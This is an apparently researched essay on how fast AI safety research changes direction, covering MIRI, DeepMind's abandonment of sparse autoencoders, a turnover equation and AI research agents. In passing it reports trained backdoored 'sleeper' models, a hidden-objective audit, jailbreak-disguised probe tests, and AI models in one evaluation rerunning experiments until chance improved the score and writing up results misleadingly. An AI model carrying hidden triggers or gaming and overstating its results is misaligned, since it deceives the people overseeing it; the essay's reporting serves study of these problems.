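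The maps by Kirchner and colleagues and by Toner and Acharya cover largely different populations. Kirchner and colleagues looked for people who saw themselves as working on alignment, and found that the field began with theorists. Toner and Acharya looked at what machine learning researchers were publishing, and found work on trained systems. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* used a still broader definition and estimated about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022, including work on algorithmic fairness and on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training examples. Most of these researchers had presumably never worked on the mathematics of agents, so they had no theoretical agenda to give up. If they count as part of the field, theory was never the majority approach.

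Even within one study, the apparent size of the field can depend on which papers are counted. Kirchner and colleagues first found that the number of alignment papers on arXiv appeared to have fallen in recent years. Suspecting that they had missed relevant articles, they trained a classifier on the papers they already had to look for more. An analyst who relied on the first count might have concluded that researchers were leaving the field.

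#### What the theorists' critics argued

No single result persuaded the field to prefer experiments. When MIRI began its mathematical work, there were no general-purpose AI systems to study, and theory was one of the few ways to learn about them. By the early 2020s, researchers could question a language model, retrain it and examine its internals. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives the most direct argument for changing. Almost all progress in deep learning had come from trial and error, often with crude tricks, so its author expected progress in aligning these systems to come the same way.

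MIRI's leaders did not dispute the history, but they thought the experiments mostly missed the central difficulty, which would appear only in systems smarter than people. Making a chatbot polite may be no evidence that the same method would work on a system that can deceive its examiners. As in Minsky and Papert's dispute with the builders of perceptrons, the two sides disagree about which problem matters. Experiments can narrow the disagreement if they reproduce the feared behaviour in an existing system.

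In 2020 Evan Hubinger was at MIRI, where he compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI and mentored a researcher who asked whether ordinary training could produce a deceptive system. By 2024 he was at Anthropic, leading an experiment that trained language models to behave well until a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he heads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Hubinger had changed his methods but was still working on much the same question. One would expect this kind of change when it is hard to move far from earlier work.

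Paul Christiano moved the other way, from leading OpenAI's alignment team to a mathematical programme called "heuristic arguments", which *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* sceptically describes as an attempt to solve alignment through proofs. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Demski and Garrabrant kept working on theory.

#### Converts or arrivals

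These named cases show that conversion happened, but it probably explains little of the shift in the field as a whole. If 20 theorists all became experimenters and the field then grew to 1,000 people, their conversion would account for at most two percentage points of the rise in experimental work, weighted by their share of the later field. These numbers are invented because nobody has published lists of who was in the field at two dates. The forum version's finding that comparatively few people did theoretical work suggests that the real figure would also be small.

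Later surveys suggest that most of the work is now experimental. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, when their number grew more than a hundredfold. Interpretability was the largest subject, followed by training methods for alignment, and then by resistance to attack and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 34 papers on testing models for particular capabilities or tendencies, 13 on how well they act on their own, and 11 on whether they understand their own situation. Machine learning conferences favour experiments, and the first count would miss theorists who post on forums. But the second survey includes forum posts, and testing trained models is prominent there too.

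### Sparse autoencoders

A much faster change among interpretability researchers concerned the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a method for splitting a network's activity into pieces that people can understand.

#### How the method works

When a language model reads a word, each layer of the network holds a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers want to know what the list means, but each number usually responds to many unrelated things. One explanation is that the network handles more concepts than the list has numbers, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a pattern across the whole list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions.

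It is a small separate network, trained to copy the list through a wide middle layer. If x is the list, the SAE computes

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

where f is a much longer list of "features", mostly zeros, and x̂ is the attempted copy of x. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the copying error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty makes the SAE reconstruct each list from a few features, when it could otherwise use all of them at once.

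Suppose the list has only two numbers and the SAE has learned three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity (3, 4) could be the first direction at strength 3 plus the second at strength 4, for a total of 7, or the third direction alone at strength 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Both reproduce the activity exactly, but the second option has the smaller total and so a lower penalty. A researcher would then collect the passages of text in which the third feature is strongest and try to identify what they have in common.

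As a side effect, the penalty makes the SAE consistently underestimate how active a feature is. If the third feature is on with strength f, the SAE minimises (5 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 5 − λ/2. With λ at 1, the estimate is 4.5 instead of 5. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, dealt with this by separating the decision about which features are on from the estimate of how strong they are, and applying the penalty only to the decision.

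#### The hopes of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 a team at Anthropic and another led by Hoagy Cunningham showed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could extract readable features from small language models. In May 2024 Anthropic reported extracting millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, and when the researchers amplified it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. If features like this covered everything a model represented, a safety team might be able to check them to see whether the model was trying to deceive someone.

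Google DeepMind's interpretability team enthusiastically adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In April 2024, the team's two main goals were applying SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science (Nanda, 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*).

Researchers could measure how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reproduced a network's activity and how few features it used, but they had no ground truth for checking whether those features were the ones the network actually used. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) notes that earlier positive results on practical tasks each studied a single example, that their comparisons varied in rigour, and that surprisingly few negative results had appeared.

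#### A test against a simpler tool

The obvious alternative to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was the linear probe, a much older technique. To train one, a researcher collects examples labelled, say, harmful or harmless, and finds a weight for each of the network's activations so that the weighted sum is high for the harmful examples. This takes little computing power. An SAE probe does the same with a few SAE features instead of the raw activations.

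Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, under conditions where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. The SAE probes did not consistently win. The researchers wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that initially promising results repeatedly misled them, and that the improvement vanished each time they found a stronger simple method to compare with. They had "really wanted SAEs to win". Two of them, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were also on DeepMind's team.

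Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained probes on 4,046 examples to recognise users with harmful intentions. They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other sources, disguised with jailbreaks (wordings meant to trick a model into complying) that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for a dangerous text to be put in capital letters. They hoped that a probe with only a few meaningful features would ignore accidental patterns in the training examples and so work better on new ones.

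| Probe | Training examples | Similar new examples | Different sources and new jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all the numbers | Fits | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE feature | Fails to fit | – | – |
| About 20 SAE features | Fits | Good | Distinctly worse |

Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. It did worse on the unfamiliar examples, so the SAE was probably discarding information the task needed.

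The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that some of the training examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in a bracket. The team removed these differences before the final comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that removing them slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the wrong cue. They also think they could have found the problem without SAEs.

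#### Who changed, and who continued

DeepMind's team cut back its research on improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Seven of the eight people who signed the 2025 report were also among the eight people who wrote the gated SAE paper, so the team changed its view with almost no turnover. The change took about a year from the team's statement of goals in April 2024. It was also persuasion in the strict sense, because researchers who had put a lot of work into a method set a test it could fail and changed direction when it did.

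Smith and colleagues called their own result disheartening but said it would not have settled the matter by itself. Other groups had reported that SAEs failed in different uses, such as making a model forget a subject or steering its behaviour, and there were few results in which SAEs beat a fair comparison. The team argued that such results should have been easier to find if SAEs were as large an advance as people had hoped. They suspected that the field had invested too much in the method and turned to other problems, such as comparing two versions of a model and studying models trained to deceive.

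They were open to returning to the method if someone made significant progress on its main faults. They also kept SAEs as a tool for exploring why a model behaves strangely.

The case for continuing rests mainly on that last use. An SAE needs no labels and might reveal something unexpected, whereas a linear probe needs labelled examples and can find only what its maker already knows to look for. In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which four teams tried to discover a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. The three teams that succeeded could use SAEs among other tools, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This is encouraging, but it does not show how much SAEs contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Anthropic also kept using transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs, to trace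 the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

Kantamneni and colleagues said that SAEs might be useful on tasks they had not tried, so the two camps could agree on every result and still disagree about what SAEs are for. Companies already need to detect harmful requests, and probes take little enough compute to run on every conversation. Many safety researchers were first attracted to SAEs as a way to find unknown dangers in future models, and researchers have no agreed metric for that.

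DeepMind released a new collection of SAEs and transcoders for its open Gemma 3 models in December 2025. Researchers elsewhere were still extending the method. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* applies it to a network trained by trial and error on a simple task. But expectations for SAEs had fallen. The 2025 edition of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* has an entry for "pragmatic interpretability", with Nanda among the names listed. This approach uses light tools such as probes on specific safety problems, without a complete account of how a network works. SAEs are now one of these tools, and few of the DeepMind researchers who once hoped they would soon deliver a full dictionary of a model's concepts still hold that hope.

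### What kind of evidence moved people

| Change | Main evidence | Who could check it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI leaves theory | Leaders' judgement of their own slow progress, then better AI models and a receptive public | Outsiders could see the models, not the private research | Two years to lose confidence, over five for the whole change |
| The field turns to experiments | Language models that researchers could study directly | Anyone with access to a model | Gradual, with no clear date |
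| DeepMind cuts SAE research | Scores against a simpler method | Anyone able to repeat the test | About a year |

The public test changed researchers' agendas fastest, and it changed a whole team's at once. The switch was easy, because someone who studies the inside of networks with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can study them with probes the next week. A theorist at MIRI who accepted the leaders' judgement would have had to become a policy analyst or find a new field. The difference in speed therefore comes partly from how much people's work had to change, and not only from the quality of the evidence.

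The three kinds of evidence also reach different audiences. The failure of MIRI's private research could persuade only people who had seen it or trusted those who had. An employee commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser thought the project had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. Someone who had already doubted the bet could take the same outcome as confirmation. Everyone could see language models improving, but experimenters saw systems worth studying, while MIRI's leaders thought they had less time left.

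#### Do researchers follow the money?

A sceptic could attribute all of these changes to funders and employers. Experiments on the most capable models need computing power and access that a few companies control. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 technical safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Someone who wants a paid job in safety research has good reason to learn the methods those companies use, whatever they think of the theory.

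The clearest support for the turnover view is the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to solve alignment within four years. MIRI's June 2024 newsletter reports that OpenAI disbanded the team after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, though no result had shown that its research was failing. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

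MIRI's history fits the objection less well. In 2020 about two thirds of its reported support came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which had funded it as a research institute. MIRI moved towards advocacy without knowing whether its old funders would follow. Its first fundraiser in six years, in late 2025, aimed for $6 million and raised just over $1.8 million, though MIRI also secured all of a matching grant. If it had been following the money, it would probably have moved into experimental research. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 did give it more freedom to choose, because they let it spend two years without a settled plan. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a new anonymous cryptocurrency investor among its largest donors in 2026, three years after the pivot.

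DeepMind's case falls in between. The company did not need to order anyone to drop SAEs, and the researchers have explained their decision with results that others can check. But a company that runs a chatbot has a use for a cheap detector of harmful requests, and the team tested SAEs on detecting such requests. Employers can influence a field through the choice of tasks without altering the results, much as DARPA did when it set the tasks for language researchers and let them choose their methods.

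Funders also decide how long researchers can keep working on an unpopular agenda. Demski and his former colleagues lost their positions although no one had refuted their theory, and a theorist without a grant soon has to find other work.

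## How fast AI safety research can change direction

DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from sparse autoencoders in about a year, while MIRI took more than five years to move from mathematics to politics. But each was a single group with its own leaders. How fast the whole field could change direction depends on how many new people arrive each year, what they choose to work on, and how often established researchers switch. Of these, only the number of arrivals has been even roughly measured.

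### How many people, and how many are new

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the most recent full count, dates from September 2025. It lists 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety research and estimates that their combined staff is equivalent to about 600 full-time researchers. About 500 more people work on policy, governance and advocacy. The same analyst found about 300 technical researchers in 2022.

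These numbers are rough estimates based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, followed by what the analyst calls an intuitive guess. The fitted growth rate of 21% a year is probably too low, because the calculation credits every organisation with its present staff in every year since its founding, so it misses growth within organisations. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. The doubling since 2022 implies 26% a year, which is probably too high, because the earlier count missed some organisations that already existed. A reader noticed that revisions kept raising the figures for past years, and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher than the current estimate. At 21% a year, 600 people in September 2025 would become about 750 by the end of 2026.

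The count does not separate new researchers from existing ones, but the field's growth implies a minimum share of newcomers. If the field doubled between 2022 and 2025, at least half of its 2025 members joined in those three years. If it grew 21% a year, at least 44% did. The real share is higher in both cases, because newcomers also replaced everyone who left.

Many newcomers arrive through short fellowships. MATS (2026), a research fellowship in alignment, security and governance, advertised a ten-week programme for the autumn and moved to three cohorts a year. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort. That makes about 360 fellows a year, nearly half the size of the technical field, though some of them work on governance or biosecurity and some were presumably in the field already. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months, and *Anthropic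 Fellows Program 2026* reports that over 40% of the first cohort joined the company. Because these programmes are so short, a field can redirect its newcomers much sooner than it could through doctorates.

### An equation for the speed of change

Suppose a field has N people, and a share p of them work on a new agenda. Each year, eN people enter the field, and a share q of them choose the new agenda. That same year, a fraction c of the people on the old agenda switch to the new one, and an equal fraction x of the people on each agenda leave the field.

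The number of people on the new agenda, pN, then changes at the rate eqN + c(1 − p)N − xpN. The field as a whole changes at the rate (e − x)N. The share p rises when the new agenda grows faster than the field does, so

dp/dt = eq + c(1 − p) − xp − p(e − x)

The two terms in x cancel, leaving

dp/dt = e(q − p) + c(1 − p)

This is a yearly version of the earlier sum that divided a field's change into conversion, entry and exit, with the exit term at zero. Entry moves the field only as long as newcomers differ from the people already there. If the rates stay constant, p approaches a ceiling of p* = (eq + c)/(e + c), and the time it takes to go from p₀ to p₁ is

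t = ln[(p* − p₀)/(p* − p₁)] / (e + c)

Here are three cases in which the new agenda goes from 10% of the field to 50%, with 80% of newcomers choosing it.

| Yearly entrants (e) | Yearly conversion (c) | Ceiling (p*) | Time from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 80% | 17 years |
| 0.3 | 0 | 80% | 2.8 years |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 88% | 1.4 years |

A field of constant size with 20-year careers would have an e of 0.05 and would change about as slowly as Planck thought. A fast-growing field changes in less than three years even if nobody converts, and in half that time if a fifth of the old agenda's people convert each year.

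### Putting in real numbers

The entry rate e equals the growth rate plus the exit rate. Growth of 21% a year corresponds to a continuous rate of about 0.19. The exit rate is a guess. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examines more than 600 former fellows, but only those who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who gave up on the field may be less likely to mention it. If 5% leave each year, e is about 0.24 and the shift takes 3.5 years even if no one changes their mind. If 15% leave, e is about 0.34 and the shift takes 2.5 years.

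The value of q is also a guess, and it affects the result more. If 60% of newcomers choose the new agenda instead of 80%, the shift takes 5.4 years at an e of 0.3. If only half do, the agenda never quite reaches 50% unless established researchers convert.

Newcomers do not choose freely, because fellows pick from the projects that mentors offer. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg sorts the projects of four programmes by theme and describes each as a bet on what to train people in. Suppose that mentors are split between the agendas in the same proportions as everyone else, and that newcomers adopt their mentor's agenda. If all mentors take the same number of people, the share of newcomers joining the new agenda (q) equals the share of researchers already on it (p), and entry changes nothing. If mentors on the new agenda each take three times as many people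 as the others, the shift takes 5.6 years. For q to be 80% when p is only 10%, they would have to take 36 times as many. A very high q is therefore plausible only if newcomers often ignore their mentors' preferences or many mentors have already switched to the new agenda.

Nobody has measured c for the field as a whole. It was close to 1 for a year in DeepMind's interpretability team, where switching was easy, and is surely much lower for people who would have to retrain, so 0.2 could be far too high or far too low.

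### What the equation omits

The equation assumes the field can sustain e, but organisations struggle to absorb the people who want to join. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others, so organisations mostly hired researchers who could already work alone. Several wanted trials longer than the usual three months, which were too short to show whether a fellow could work independently. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said in 2026 that it could raise the money to grow but lacked the people, though it offered salaries of up to $503,000. METR had 35 staff, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider interview.

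Hiring is also slow. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, and one organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Most of the professionals were not looking for research jobs, so the evidence for technical hiring is indirect, but it suggests that people outside the field who become enthusiastic about a new agenda could take a long time to start working on it.

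Training programmes add a further delay. Most run once or twice a year with short application windows, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Applications for the autumn MATS cohort closed on 7 June and the fellowship ended on 4 December, so a mentor who changed agenda in mid-June would have had no new trainees until the following year. Trainees then spend a few months looking for jobs, so a change in mentors' views probably takes close to a year to reach the workforce, on top of the times in the table.

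Grants have a similar effect on conversion. A researcher with a two-year grant will usually finish the project even if the arguments for it weaken. If everyone held two-year grants and could switch only at renewal, c could not exceed about 0.5, even if one result persuaded the whole field at once.

The large AI companies can change direction faster than this because their managers can reassign staff. The 2025 count lists 30 safety researchers at DeepMind, or 5% of the field, though a reader thought there were more than 40. One reorganisation there could move as many people as would enter the field in three months in the 2.8-year case. Some work is also done only inside these companies. The people MATS interviewed said that outsiders can't study how to add a safety measure to a commercial model without making the model worse at other things, and that the companies mostly fill such jobs from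 their own engineers. A few managers could therefore redirect a good part of the field within weeks.

The equation also assumes that people convert only from the old agenda to the new one. That is reasonable when a trusted test favours the new agenda, as the ImageNet contest did for deep learning. But safety researchers have no agreed test of whether an agenda is succeeding, so some people will drift back. If a fifth of the new agenda's people returned each year while a fifth of the old agenda's people converted, the third case would take 2.0 years instead of 1.4, and the new agenda would settle at 63% of the field instead of 88%. Weak tests can also help a worse approach persist, as in the model of false paradigms.

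### Whether AI agents shorten the lag

AI agents might speed up a change. They can do much of the programming that makes it hard for a researcher to switch subjects, which would raise c. Anyone with enough computing power can also put agents to work on a new agenda immediately, without recruiting or training people. How much this helps depends on how good agents are at research, and two evaluations from October 2026 gave conflicting results.

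In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested what they call experimental taste, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They wrote eight open-ended machine learning tasks, in areas including how to align models against hostile prompts. The model under test proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them on a single processor for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

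The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it matched the scores of their best attempts in less than half the computing time. The uncertainty is large (1.15 to 4.37) because the model's advantage varied greatly between tasks. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, improved more steadily and doubled about every 15 months.

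Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. None contained a component missing from the existing literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The tasks may simply reward carefully combining known methods, in which case they can't show whether a model could found a research agenda.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test by Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a training method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time to match a recent human method, published too late for the models to have seen it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve on the starting point. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better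 than they were. Newer models that knew the human method still failed to match it.

These results fit together if agents are strong on problems that come with a quick, reliable score and weak on those that don't. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same distinction on the basis of two case studies. Jaffe and Sherburn tested it directly by withholding the scoring function from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four tasks, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With only four tasks the fall could be chance, and the model was at a disadvantage because the experts had kept their scores. Still, a safety researcher working on deception in future systems has no scoring function.

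Agents may therefore speed up a change towards some agendas and slow it down towards others. Suppose, generously, that an efficiency of 2.3 means 2.3 times as much useful work per person. If only the new agenda has quick tests, its supporters do half of the field's work once they make up 30% of the field's people. With an e of 0.3 and no conversion, that takes 1.1 years instead of 2.8. If only the old agenda has quick tests, the new one needs 70% of the people to do half of the work, which takes 6.4 years.

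People also have to check what agents produce, especially when the write-ups are misleading. Senior researchers are the obvious people to do this, but there are already too few of them to train newcomers. The organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. A field that recruits less has to rely more on its existing members changing their minds. If automation cut e from 0.3 to 0.1, the shift would take 8.5 years without conversion, and 2.2 years if a fifth of the old agenda's people converted each year.

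#### Compared with the pace of AI progress

Agents are also speeding up the development of the systems that safety researchers study. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with AI assistance accounting for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

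When AI progress is twice as fast as before, a change of direction that takes 2.8 years spans as much progress as 5.6 years would have at the earlier pace. Experiments designed for one generation of models may no longer apply by the time most of the field adopts them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure, which makes it harder to tell when a research agenda has fallen behind.

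The lag could matter even more if the acceleration is self-reinforcing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Both treat this as a possibility, not a forecast to rely on. If it happened, even the fastest case in the table would be too slow, and only changes of direction that a few companies could order immediately would matter.

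### The risk of settling too early

A field that changes direction quickly can also settle on the wrong one. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who choose between methods and learn from their own results and those of some colleagues. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), he found that in some circumstances a community is more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, and that there is a robust trade-off between reliability and speed.

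When results spread quickly, a field can abandon a better method by mistake, because people stop collecting evidence about a method once they have dropped it. Suppose an established method works half the time, and a new one works 60% of the time, though nobody knows this yet. The first group to try the new method tests it ten times and has a 17% chance of four successes or fewer. If every other group hears about such a result at once and loses interest, nobody will discover that it was bad luck. If only a few neighbours hear, the rest will keep testing the method and will probably find out how good it is.

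Safety researchers are much closer to the first situation. There are few of them, many trained in the same programmes, and they read the same forums. An influential negative result, or news that a leading laboratory has dropped a method, can reach most of them in a day.

Critics doubt how far the simulations apply to real fields. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that the benefit of limited communication disappears under many other assumptions, and a real community usually cannot tell which assumptions fit it. There is more support for the broader idea of transient diversity, a period in which scientists pursue rival approaches before settling on one. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things help groups by prolonging this period, including people's reluctance to change their habits. But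 *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* questions whether diversity is what makes inquiry efficient.

*How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that anything that keeps rival approaches alive can also do harm, by delaying agreement on a theory that is already successful. Comparing the table's second and third cases gives a rough idea of this harm for AI safety. A field whose established members never change their views takes 1.4 years longer to change direction. At the doubled pace, AI would progress as much in that time as it previously did in nearly three years.

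If the fast field has chosen the wrong agenda, switching back takes a similar amount of time. Suppose the new agenda has reached its ceiling of 88% of the field when researchers discover that the old one was better. With the same rates in reverse, the old agenda needs another 1.4 years to recover half the field, counting from when somebody notices the mistake. Noticing it would depend largely on the remaining 12%, about 90 people in a field of 750, who would have needed jobs and grants for as long as their agenda looked like a failure.
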